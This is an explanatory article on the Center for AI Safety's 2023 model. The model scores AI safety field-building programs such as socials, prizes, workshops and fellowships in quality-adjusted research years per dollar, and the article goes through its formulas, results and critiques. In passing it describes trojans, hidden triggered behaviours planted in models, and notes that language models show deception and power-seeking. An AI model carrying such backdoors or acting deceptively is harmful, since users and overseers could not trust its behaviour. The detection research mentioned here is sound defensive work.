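# The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model for AI safety field-building programs

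## What the model was built to compare

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a model that estimates how much AI safety research a dollar buys when spent on a course, a prize, a student group or a conference event. This kind of work is called field-building. It brings more people into a research field or directs existing researchers to better problems. The model converts every program's results into one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, research on making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

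The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* estimates that a social, an informal gathering at a machine learning conference, costs $5,200 and produces 29,000 QARYs per million dollars. Paying a talented scientist to do safety research for a year produces 170 per million dollars, even though the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher. The social is therefore about 170 times as cost-effective, mostly because it is cheaper. The scientist costs $500,000, nearly a hundred times as much. The social also produces more in total, with 150 QARYs to the scientist's 84. CAIS did not conclude that funders should replace scientists with socials, and it expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

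Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Its stated mission, in Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, is to reduce large-scale risks from AI through safety research, field-building and advocacy for safety standards. It is best known for a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, released in May 2023 and signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies. According to Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building*, the organization offers workshops, competitions, social events, fellowships and online resources to build the field because it considers AI safety too big a problem for any single research lab.

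Outside donors pay for much of this, often funding several programs with one grant. According to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023), a grant record from the foundation Good Ventures, CAIS received $1,433,000 that February for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. CAIS wanted a model to help answer questions such as whether that money would have done more good if all of it had gone to the prizes.

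The standard tool is cost-effectiveness analysis. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, define it as expressing an outcome in nonmonetary terms, typically its natural units, and comparing costs and outcomes with those of competing interventions or an established standard. The QARY is more artificial than a natural unit such as lives saved, because someone has to choose what fraction of a scientist's year an engineer's or a student's year is worth. CAIS also inverts the usual ratio, which the Academies define as cost divided by outcome. It divides QARYs by millions of dollars, so a higher number is better.

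CAIS released the model on 10 July 2023 as three posts, the code, and a public spreadsheet. The posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and effort. *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs* introduces the approach, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers programs whose effect on research comes years later, and the post on professional programs covers events for people who already do research. The code, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, is free for anyone to reuse under the MIT License, and CAIS thought others could easily adapt it to fields other than AI safety. The spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, has separate tabs for contentious concepts, for the inputs, and for the values the model derives from those inputs.

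CAIS commissioned this work. Hendrycks, its director, gave high-level guidance early and later did what CAIS calls a small amount of sanity checks. CAIS also thanks Zhang for guidance, Aron Lajko for research assistance, and anonymous practitioners for help with the assumptions.

### The seven programs

Four of the programs are for students. CAIS describes the Atlas Fellowship as a 10-day in-person program that gave selected high school students scholarships and a chance to meet one another. AI safety was a small part of it. The core subjects advertised for its second year were epistemic rationality, markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. Risk from artificial general intelligence was an elective, alongside climate change and math puzzles. A count of AI safety research years therefore misses much of what Atlas was for, as CAIS acknowledged. Atlas had raised $10 million by July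 2022, half from Open Philanthropy and half from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. It announced in November 2023 that it was closing.

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a ten-week summer course that CAIS ran in 2022 on machine learning and its safety problems, mostly for undergraduates. Its project manager, Thomas Woodside, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Of the graduates, 90% had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism before the course, which matters for estimating its effect because the model gives credit only for research that would not have happened otherwise. By the time of the model, CAIS had discontinued MLSS in favor of a successor that it expected to be more cost-effective.

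The student group is a hypothetical composite of real, expensive, high-engagement groups at top universities, like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Unlike the other three student programs, it draws in PhD students as well as younger students. The undergraduate stipends are based on a real program, CAIS's ML Safety Student Scholarship, which supports students who have found a mentor for safety research. CAIS currently lists the scholarship at $2,000.

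The other three programs took place at NeurIPS and were aimed at people already in the profession. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when triggered. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organizers wanted better methods for finding trojans designed to escape detection, and the entrants greatly improved on strong baselines. The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was the $5,200 gathering. Its output depends on attendance, and CAIS made a very rough estimate of how many people stayed longer than five minutes. The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop had both an audience and a paper competition. About $100,000 of its $110,000 budget went to awards, some of them for authors who added an existential risk analysis to their paper's appendix.

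CAIS set these seven beside two baseline programs, hypothetical cases in which a donor directly pays one scientist for a year, or one PhD student for five years, to work on trojans. (The introduction has "anomaly detection" where both detailed posts have "trojans"; the calculations use the weight for trojans.)

At least four of the seven programs were CAIS's own: MLSS, the stipends, the Trojan competition and the workshop. CAIS therefore had an obvious temptation to favor its own work. The student results, at least, do not seem to show much favoritism, since MLSS scored below both baselines, but the conference events all scored above them.

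### Why write a model down at all

CAIS expected many of its readers to approve of explicit models in principle but few to build them. Effective altruists have long used cost-effectiveness estimates in global development and animal welfare. CAIS acknowledges that such estimates may be harder to make for AI safety, but gives two reasons for trying.

One purpose of the model is to improve decisions. An organization choosing among programs wants to know which assumptions its view of a program depends on, what further information would be most useful, how large the program should be, and how to divide a budget. Building a model requires the organization to answer these questions, or at least shows which answers are missing.

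The other reason is communication. Two organizations that disagree about a program can use a model to find the assumption on which they differ and see how much it matters. CAIS demonstrates this with the research discount rate, which is how much less a year of research is worth if it starts a year later. At the default rate of 20%, one research year today is worth six that start eight years from now, about when a student entering the third year of college would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because it requires studying more advanced AI systems, would trade one research year today for 0.23 of a research year at that date. The value of the same future work differs by a factor of about 26 between these two rates, and that alone can change whether student or professional programs look more cost-effective.

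I think the second reason is stronger, because a model can expose a disagreement as long as its inputs are written down where others can object to them, whereas it can improve decisions only if those inputs are at least roughly right. CAIS's statements fit this view. It wanted the models to support strategic decisions without determining them, and it urged people with different views, or with other interventions to suggest, to publish their own quantitative models.

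### Research years instead of risk

People fund AI safety mostly to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. CAIS considered measuring programs in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk, and agreed that this would make different kinds of program easier to compare. It chose research years instead because estimating risk directly would need strong assumptions about how more research turns into less risk. It argued that research years still allow comparison across programs and break down into parts that evidence can inform, such as how many researchers a program reaches and what they work on afterward. Those parts also show a program's effects sooner, so organizers can learn from them. Woodside, for instance, planned to survey the MLSS students the following spring to see what they were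 doing.

This is a reasonable choice for ranking research programs against one another. If every QARY lowers existential risk by the same small amount, k, then a program's risk reduction per dollar is k times its QARYs per dollar, and k cancels out of any comparison between two programs. The social is then 170 times as cost-effective as the scientist, whatever the value of k.

But k has to be the same for both. Threshold effects, which CAIS lists among the things its models may ignore, would break this assumption. For example, if a safety problem can only be solved by one group working on it for two years, a hundred people each working separately for a week would achieve very little, even though their work adds up to about two research years.

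CAIS avoids putting a number on the whole path from research to survival, but its model still depends on speculative judgments about parts of that path. The model weights each topic by its relevance, meaning the number of hours of adversarial robustness research that CAIS would trade for one hour on that topic. Trojans research gets a weight of 10, which is hard to justify without believing that it does more to make AI safe than robustness research does. That belief is a judgment about risk, even if it isn't expressed in basis points. The discount rate involves another such judgment, since CAIS notes that a shorter wait for advanced AI would be a reason for a higher rate.

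A funder deciding how much to spend on field-building in total, or how to weigh it against policy work, does need k. The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates what avoiding the risk would be worth, but it does not supply k. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on mitigation, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment." The CAIS model cannot provide that effectiveness because it estimates what spending achieves in research years and does not convert them into reductions in risk.

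CAIS acknowledged this difficulty and suggested either modeling how QARYs affect later outcomes, such as highly cited papers or existential risk, or fixing an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. A fixed rate would keep a funder's priorities consistent, but not necessarily correct. The three posts include neither such a model nor an exchange rate.

### What CAIS disclaimed

The introduction calls the analysis "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict," and warns readers against taking its numbers out of context. CAIS adds that the numbers are "not necessarily endorsed fully by CAIS." This is odd, because CAIS commissioned the figures, based them partly on its own staff's expertise, and released them under its own name. It also tells readers that the parameter values reflect its worldview. I think the relevance weights and the discount rate express views that CAIS holds,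 but that it would not defend the final figure of 29,000.

CAIS repeats the warning in both detailed posts and gives two main reasons. First, the models are reductionist and may leave out factors that turn out to be crucial, including interactions between programs, threshold effects and diffuse effects. Second, the assumptions are first-pass guesses, and CAIS writes that most were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought." CAIS then adjusted them ad hoc to make them consistent with one another and to deal with differences of belief between its staff and outside practitioners. In some cases it redefined a parameter after the practitioners had given their answers, so the parameter in the model may differ from the one they were asked to estimate. CAIS adds that a program with a low score may still belong in a portfolio.

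CAIS adds an extra caution about Atlas. It had not discussed the parameter values with the fellowship's key organizers, who were too busy when CAIS contacted them. To compensate, CAIS leaned toward optimism wherever it was deeply uncertain about an outside program, so it assumed much better research prospects for Atlas participants who skip a PhD than for those of other programs. Its figures were also biased against Atlas in one way, because they were based on a recent round of the fellowship and Atlas was about to cut its stipends. Atlas still ranked last of the seven. The optimistic assumptions make that ranking somewhat more believable as a measure of research output alone, but they also mean that Atlas's score is not CAIS's best estimate, and the results table does not mark this difference.

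## How a program's budget becomes research years

CAIS uses the same calculation to rank the social first and Atlas last. It estimates how many people a program reaches, what careers they go on to have, and what they work on and when. It then makes the same estimate for a world without the program and takes the difference.

The definition of a QARY already fixes who does the research, how able and productive they are, what they work on and when. In its post on student programs, the Center for AI Safety adds two more conditions, making seven: a year means 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, and the researcher stays in the AI profession. Work that misses one of these conditions still counts, but at a different rate. A year of an engineer's work is worth less than one QARY, and a scientist's year on a more relevant topic is worth more. The formula for one participant is:

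QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour's work by a given type of researcher, relative to an hour's work by a research scientist. Ability is the value of an hour's work by a researcher, relative to an hour's work by an average member of the machine learning research community. CAIS treats both as constant over time, so they are outside the integral. The integral adds up everything else over the 60 years after the program starts. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in ability causes a tenfold error in the result.

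A program's benefit is the expected QARYs with the program minus the expected QARYs without it. *Parameters*, the guide to the code's input files, explains that CAIS writes two matching sets of inputs for each program, one with the program and one without it. In a simplified example with the same budget as the MLSS course, students who go into research through a PhD work on topics with an average relevance of 2 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. Some inputs are probability distributions instead of single numbers, so the published benefits are averages.

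### A simple example

CAIS starts with an imaginary program that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. They graduate in two years and work until 60 years from now, so each has a 58-year career. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which CAIS enters as a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. CAIS assumes they have average ability, always work at peak productivity and never leave AI, and it counts a year of research late in their careers as much as one today. The program leads them to work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of something with a relevance of 0.

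- With the program, each student produces 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.
- Without it, each student produces 0.
- The benefit is 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs.
- The cost-effectiveness is 11.6 / 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The 2% chance of becoming a scientist is the same with or without the program, so the program's whole benefit comes from changing what scientists work on.

CAIS uses a similar example for professionals. A $100,000 program reaches 100 working researchers and gives each of them a 1% chance of spending the next 60 years on adversarial robustness. That comes to 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. Each researcher yields about half as much as each student, but costs $1,000 to reach instead of $20,000.

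### Adding the details of real programs

CAIS then replaces these simple assumptions in four stages, which can change a program's score greatly. The score for undergraduate stipends, for example, goes from 560 QARYs per $1 million to 2,600, then to 18,000, and finally to 340.

**Costs and participants.** The stipend program has a budget of $50,000. About $1,900 of this is fixed whatever the number of students, and nearly all the rest pays for students. With every student still producing 1.16 QARYs, CAIS calculates a benefit of 28 QARYs, or 560 per $1 million. Dividing 28 by 1.16 implies about 24 students, at roughly $2,000 each. The same calculation for Atlas implies about 110 students at around $80,000 each, so Atlas starts at only 15 QARYs per $1 million. For the student group, CAIS counts only the students who are new that year, about a third of those who meaningfully take part.

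Prizes need an extra step because a higher expected award attracts more entrants, which lowers the award each can expect. CAIS solves for the number of entrants at which the expected award would attract exactly that many people.

To become a professional researcher, an undergraduate has to pursue safety research seriously, perhaps get into a top PhD program, and then find a job at a strong research institution. CAIS estimates the chance of each step with and without the field-building program. It then weights an hour of work by career, counting a scientist's as 1, a professor's as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1.

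CAIS expects PhD students to be worth more after they graduate, about 0.67 of a scientist on average, allowing for the chances that they become scientists, professors or engineers. This average depends heavily on the weight for professors, who count as 10 scientists each, so even a 5% chance of becoming one would add 0.5. Because a student's value changes at graduation, the calculation has to treat the years during and after a PhD separately, although the formula treats scientist-equivalence as constant over a career.

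This stage raises the figure for the stipends from 560 to 2,600 per $1 million. The social's figure rises from 34,000 to 77,000 because many attendees are professors. The Trojan Detection Challenge's figure falls from 1,800 to 690 because it attracts many engineers.

CAIS varies ability much less than relevance. It puts the average ability of Atlas students at about 1.1, MLSS students at 0.9, and stipend recipients at about 1. PhD students in the student group get 1.5, and everyone in the professional programs gets 1. CAIS keeps the range narrow because it is hard to predict how much students will differ as researchers, even though publication records may later show very large differences. The figure for the stipends rises again, from 2,600 to 18,000, almost entirely because of relevance, since the recipients have roughly average ability.

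The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how relevance works. CAIS assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter already have a 50% chance of working on relevant trojans research, with a relevance of 10. Otherwise they work on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average before the contest is therefore 5.05:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

After the contest, 2% of their research shifts to trojans, and the average becomes 5.15. The increase is small partly because half of that 2% was already about trojans, so only about 1% of the research changes topic. Engineers don't change topic. All the entrants also work on trojans during the contest, but only briefly.

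A gain of 0.1 is still ten times the gain in the simple professional example, where a 1% chance of moving from 0 to 1 adds 0.01. This difference is the main reason the contest's score rises from 690 to 5,500 at this stage, even though CAIS assumes the contest barely changes anyone's research.

The last stage adjusts for researchers working below their peak productivity, researchers leaving AI, and the lower value of later research. CAIS discounts later research mainly because it thinks early work has more influence on a young field. This stage reduces the estimate for the stipends from 900 QARYs to 17, or from 18,000 to 340 per $1 million.

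### Why discounting takes away so much

All three professional programs lose about 14-fold at this stage. CAIS names discounting as the most important reason, and our own calculation suggests that it could account for nearly all of the fall. At the default rate of 20%, a year's work starting t years from now is worth 0.8ᵗ as much as one starting today. A career that starts now and never ends is then worth:

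∫₀^∞ 0.8ᵗ dt = 1 / ln(1.25) ≈ 4.5 present-day years

Without discounting, 60 years of research are worth 60 of today's research years. Discounting reduces that to about 4.5, a 13-fold fall, which is close to the 14-fold fall that CAIS reports. The 4.5 assumes a career that never ends, but stopping at 60 years makes no practical difference because a year of research is by then worth about a millionth of a year today. This calculation gives the right scale, but the close match is partly luck, since productivity and attrition also lower the total and few people do research for 60 years.

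It also means that half the value of a career starting today comes from roughly its first three years. Most of a professional program's estimated value therefore comes from what people do soon after it, so CAIS's assumption that its effects last for decades matters less than it might seem.

Students' careers lose more value because they start later. The hypothetical undergraduates begin research in two years, when a year of work is worth 0.64 of a year today. Their 58-year careers are therefore worth about 2.9 present-day years, and the program's score falls from 58 per $1 million to 2.9. A career that starts eight years from now, after a PhD, is worth only about 0.75 present-day years. CAIS reports a fall of about 50-fold for both the stipends and MLSS, and about 70-fold for Atlas, whose participants are youngest. The fall for the student group is only about 20-fold because some of its members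 are already doing PhDs.

### The final results

CAIS added two hypothetical programs to the seven it evaluated. The power aversion prize is like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but it has $15,000 less in awards and focuses on making AI systems less inclined to seek power. CAIS gives that topic a relevance of 100. The cheaper workshop is the NeurIPS workshop with $75,000 less in awards.

| Program | Cost | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
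|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
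| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Among the student programs, CAIS attributes Atlas's low score to its high cost per participant and MLSS's low score to its small effect on the relevance of students' later research. The stipends did well on every factor.

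According to CAIS, moving the power aversion prize from a topic with a relevance of 10 to one with a relevance of 100 makes its benefits 10 times as large. But CAIS's results for this prize and the trojan contest differ by a factor of about 19 (490 QARYs and 26 QARYs), even though the power aversion prize has the smaller budget.

The likely explanation is that many entrants in the trojan contest already worked on trojans. If the entrants in the new prize also started at an average relevance of 5.05, moving 2% of their research to a topic with a relevance of 100 would add about 1.9, which is 19 times the 0.1 that the trojan contest added. CAIS doesn't give the starting relevance for the new prize's entrants, so this is a guess. If it is right, much of the prize's advantage comes from choosing a topic that few entrants already work on.

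### The two baselines

Both baselines assume that the donor finds someone with 10 times the average ability and moves them from research with a relevance of 0 to research on trojans, which has a relevance of 10. Before any other adjustment, a year of a scientist's work is therefore worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Discounting within that year reduces this to about 90. In a comment under the student post, the CAIS team explained that productivity slightly below its peak lowers it further, to 84. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the code and found every ability setting in the parameter files equal to 1, although the published 84 makes sense only if the factor of 10 is included.

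The PhD baseline is harder to reproduce. In its rough explanation, the team multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for a student's productivity halfway through a PhD, by 0.1 for the weight on PhD students, by 5 years, and by about 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5. The team added that correcting the errors in these rough numbers would give 8.4, but the published figure is 8.7.

Correcting the discount raises the estimate to 15, further from 8.7, because research spread evenly over five years keeps about 0.6 of its value at a discount rate of 20% a year. To reach 8.7, productivity would have to average about 0.29 instead of 0.5. Zhang, commenting as oliver z, pointed out that students grow a lot during a PhD, so their early years are less productive than their last. This explains a little of the gap, because discounting gives the early years more weight, but even a student who rose steadily from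 zero to peak productivity would average about 0.41 after that weighting. Attrition or fewer research hours might explain the rest, but the team's explanation includes neither.

The student costs $50,000 a year and the scientist $500,000, so the student costs a tenth as much per year and counts for a tenth as much per hour. These cancel out, so the student's low weight doesn't explain why the PhD baseline is less cost-effective than the scientist. The difference between 35 and 170 comes from lower productivity, the wait for later years of work, and other factors missing from the team's explanation.

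CAIS also makes both baselines look worse by counting no benefit after their funding ends, whereas it credits a social with small changes to research for decades. If the scientist kept working on trojans for the rest of a long career without further funding, that would add about 360 QARYs, before allowing for productivity and attrition. That case is extreme, but even a 10% chance of it would add 36 QARYs to the original 84. A funder who expects a good grant to permanently change what a scientist works on should therefore expect a smaller gap between the scientist and the professional programs.

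### What the next dollar buys

The table gives average returns, meaning each program's total benefit divided by its total cost. A funder deciding whether to give a program more money needs to know its marginal return, which is how much the extra money would achieve.

The original workshop costs $75,000 more than the cheaper version and produces 110 more QARYs. That extra money buys about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 7,000 for the first $35,000 and an average of 3,300 for the whole workshop. The extra awards are still almost nine times as cost-effective as the scientist baseline. But on the model's figures, someone with $110,000 would do better to run the cheaper workshop and a power aversion prize, which together cost $85,000 and produce 740 QARYs, compared with 360 for the original workshop.

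The same reasoning explains why the social shouldn't get the whole budget. Its score is for a single $5,200 event. To keep that score, a $1 million budget would have to fund about 190 such events and draw nearly 60,000 attendees as senior and as open to changing their research as the first few hundred. A single larger social wouldn't keep the score either, because the number of researchers willing to come doesn't keep growing in proportion to the budget.

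CAIS uses curves to relate a program's variable spending to its number of participants. It fitted the curves informally, using survey answers about attendance at the original budgets and intuition for other budgets. It warns readers to treat them with "healthy skepticism." Because the social scales poorly on these curves, CAIS concludes that a funder with a sizable budget and only these programs to choose from would probably want to run several at once.

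The combined benefit of several programs may be less than the sum of their separate benefits, though. A social, a workshop and a prize at the same conference could reach many of the same people, and a researcher who has already changed topic after the workshop can't be persuaded to do so again at the social. CAIS excludes people who submit papers from its count of workshop attendees to avoid counting them twice, but it doesn't model overlap between programs. It notes that running socials at different conferences might reduce the overlap, but doesn't estimate the effect.

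## Where the inputs came from and how much depends on them

CAIS had to estimate inputs that nobody had measured. For the social and the workshop, the most important input is how much the event changes what people work on afterward, because almost all of their estimated benefit comes from that change. CAIS asked practitioners with direct experience of each program which topics participants would work on with the program and without it. CAIS then decided how much each topic was worth. Together, these judgments give the average relevance of participants' research with and without the program.

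The Center for AI Safety conceded in a footnote that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter."

### The workshop's 107 papers

The posts explained this procedure but didn't include the practitioners' answers. On LessWrong, a forum where CAIS also published the work, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan asked for the arithmetic behind the scores for the social and the workshop. The scores seemed to depend heavily on how many researchers the two events had converted, and Filan couldn't find where those estimates came from. Oliver Zhang replied, using the workshop's paper competition as an example.

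The example starts with about 107 submitted papers. Practitioners thought that without the workshop about 3% of them would be on topics with a relevance of 100, such as making AI systems averse to power. Another 30% would be on topics with a relevance of 10, such as trojans, 30% would have a relevance of 1, and most of the rest 0.1. Zhang gave the resulting average as 3.41, but the shares he listed give nearly twice that:

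0.03 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 6.3

Either the average or one of the shares is wrong. Changing the share for the most relevant topics from 3% to 0.03% would lower the average to about 3.41, but so would other corrections, and Zhang's comment isn't enough to tell which number is wrong.

The mistake should matter little for the workshop's score. The model subtracts research without the program from research with it, so any paper that would exist in both cases cancels out. What counts is the small group of papers that the practitioners expected the workshop itself to produce:

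| Relevance | Expected papers | Chance that the workshop caused them | Added relevance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 9.45. Spread over 107 papers, that raises average relevance by about 0.09, which fits the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that CAIS gives for the lasting effects of its professional programs. More than half of the gain comes from the practitioners' guess that about one workshop in twenty would produce one extra paper on a topic like power aversion.

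Filan replied that he still had no strong sense of where the practitioners' numbers came from or why they believed them. He wrote that this might be fine for an organization that wants to turn its own intuitions into decisions, but that it wasn't obviously very useful to anyone else.

Zhang had also argued that the ranking of the programs doesn't depend much on these guesses. The programs' effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about 2, while their costs per participant differ by about 20 and the average seniority of their participants, measured in scientist-equivalents, by about 7. By his factors, the social costs a twentieth as much per person as the Trojan Detection Challenge and its attendees count for 7 times as much, but its effect on relevance is about half as large. That makes the social about 70 times as cost-effective, which is close to the published ratio of 74.

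But the factor of 2 is itself a guess. Filan pointed out that CAIS's chart changes relevance by the same amount for every program, so their order stays the same. If workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, the order would change. Zhang showed that the ranking follows from the practitioners' answers, but Filan was asking why anyone should trust those answers.

### One line of code behind the social

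A reader on the EA Forum ran the code to see how the social had reached 150 QARYs. The average relevance of attendees' research rises from 0.206 without the social to 0.2574 with it. The reader found an increase of 25% surprising for a single social event, and traced it to one expression, which the code divides by 400:

(0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100) / 400 ≈ 0.0515

The second term supplies 20 of the 20.6 units in the numerator, or 97% of the gain. The reader took the expression to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2, but it could also mean that CAIS expected 0.2 people to move to a topic with a relevance of 100. The second reading seems more likely, because 100 is the value CAIS gives to power aversion and because Zhang's workshop example has the same form, with 0.05 papers multiplied by 100. Both readings give the same total, but the first implies that about a third of the attendees change their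 research slightly, while the second implies a one-in-five chance that a single person changes topic completely and almost all the other attendees continue their research unchanged.

The rest of the social's score is easy to rebuild. The reader's run had about 310 attendees on average, who counted as 680 scientists after weighting for seniority. Professors count as 10 scientists each and nobody else counts for more than 1, so at least 41 of the 310 must have been professors. Multiplying by 60 years of research, and then by the 4.5 present-day years that remain after discounting, gives:

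- 680 × 0.0514 × 60 ≈ 2,100 QARYs before discounting
- 680 × 0.0514 × 4.5 ≈ 160 QARYs after discounting

The Center for AI Safety published the figures 2,100 and 150. The social's huge score therefore follows from CAIS's assumptions and need not reflect a hidden error. The score is about half a research year for each person who stayed longer than five minutes. The reader was still surprised and asked whether CAIS knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had started at the social.

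Without the second term, the social would produce about 4 QARYs, or 840 per $1 million. That is still five times the scientist baseline but a quarter of the workshop's 3,300, so the social ranks first only because of those 20 units.

The result also depends on how relevant CAIS considers power aversion research. If the second reading is right and a funder values this research the same as trojans research, with a relevance of 10 instead of 100, the social falls to about 3,700 per $1 million. The scientist, who works on trojans, stays at 170. Changing the relevance of one topic can therefore shrink the gap between the two from 170-fold to about 20-fold.

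The reader also found a smaller problem. The code divides the total gain by 400 attendees, but its own attendance figures average about 312. If 312 is right, each attendee gained more than CAIS assumed, and the model should credit the social with about 190 QARYs instead of 150.

In a comment under the post on student programs, a reader pointed out that the ability settings in the parameter files all equal 1. The reader also printed the average ability for all the models and got 1 again. That result conflicts with the baselines and with the values CAIS published for students, such as 1.1 for Atlas and 1.5 for PhD students in the student group.

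The difference is about 10% for most of the student programs, but it would be tenfold for the scientist. An ability of 1 would cut the baseline from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17. CAIS probably applied the factor of 10 somewhere outside those files.

CAIS did not reply beneath either comment. A later reader asked which inputs reflected CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys, and nobody answered there either. CAIS's code repository shows only three commits, or saved sets of changes, which suggests that CAIS made few revisions after releasing the model.

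### What the sensitivity tests show

CAIS tested how much its results change when the inputs change. For relevance, it imagined that every participant starts on research with a relevance of 0 and has some chance of moving to a better topic. In the version for professional programs, the new topic has a relevance of 10. CAIS concluded that two plausible views could lead to results more than a thousand times apart, because people disagree about both how many participants would move and how much the new topic is worth. In the model, a 100% chance of moving to a topic with a relevance of 10 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving to one with a relevance of 1,000.

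CAIS then changed the inputs it calls less contentious by much smaller amounts. It multiplied or divided the gap in value between scientists and other researchers by about 3.2. It used a factor of about 1.8 for the number of researchers per competition entry, the hours they spent on each entry, and the share of senior people among the participants. For the student programs, it also changed the chance of getting a research job by a factor of 1.3.

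CAIS called the student results "surprisingly stable." The only change that moved any student program's score by a factor of 3.2 or more was to scientist-equivalence for the student group, which includes current PhD students.

This stability shouldn't be very surprising, because the model mostly multiplies its inputs together. Changing one input by a factor of 1.8 will usually change the result by a factor of about 1.8 or less. The test would be more informative if CAIS had chosen each range to match its uncertainty about that input. CAIS also changed these inputs one at a time, although several could be wrong in the same direction. If four independent factors were each 1.8 times too high, the score would be about ten times too high.

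The social's results were less stable than those of the other professional programs, mainly because of how the test for higher labor costs works. The test multiplies working hours by 1.8 and wages by 1.3. About $2,700 of the social's budget goes to fixed costs, and if these are mostly labor, the test raises them to about $6,400. CAIS holds the total budget at $5,250, so no money is left for attendees and the benefit falls to zero. A real organizer would presumably spend a bit more. At double the cost and with the same attendance, the social would still produce about 15,000 QARYs per $1 million.

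Some inputs are ranges instead of single numbers, but the ranges may be too narrow. In a simplified example in *Parameters*, the chance that a student on the MLSS course seriously pursues safety research is a distribution centered on 10%. The distribution is about as narrow as it would be if CAIS had followed 300 students and seen 30 of them do so, but the actual course had 63 graduates.

### Is research today worth more than research later?

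The discount rate is the other input that people can reasonably set very differently. CAIS chose 20% partly because new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. Someone who joins a field of three researchers can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300, and good work on a neglected topic is less likely to happen without them. CAIS guessed that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, had started a year earlier, the field would have 20% more researchers. It also considered 30% plausible.

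The opposing view is that the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only later researchers will have. CAIS replied that existing language models are useful to study because they show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that work on benchmarks and evaluations should still apply if AI systems change. It agreed with the objection in part, expecting research on power-seeking and deception to become more relevant once language models worked as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. CAIS still thought the case for early work was stronger overall, but agents are now in wide use, so by its reasoning some safety research has become more valuable since 2023.

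This disagreement affects the order of the student programs but not that of the professional programs, which all influence research that starts immediately. The student group ranks first among the student programs at very high discount rates, because its PhD students will produce research soonest, but ties for last at very low rates.

CAIS reports that undergraduate stipends become the best-performing program at very low discount rates. Removing discounting would not be enough, because even before CAIS adjusts for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, the social produces 394,000 QARYs per $1 million and the stipends produce 18,000. The stipends probably overtake the social only if research becomes much more valuable over time.

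Even raising the discount rate from CAIS's 20% to 30%, which CAIS also found plausible, matters for students. It cuts the value of a long career by almost four-fifths if the career starts in eight years, compared with a bit more than a third if it starts today.

Later data on the field's growth fit CAIS's default discount rate fairly well. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. The field therefore grew by about 26% a year, while a curve fitted to the data since 2010 gives 21%. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the field's size, these growth rates imply discount rates of about 21% and 17%.

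The true growth rate may be higher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists one staff figure and a founding date for each organization. If the curve uses that figure for every year since an organization's founding, Google DeepMind counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, and the early field looks larger than it was.

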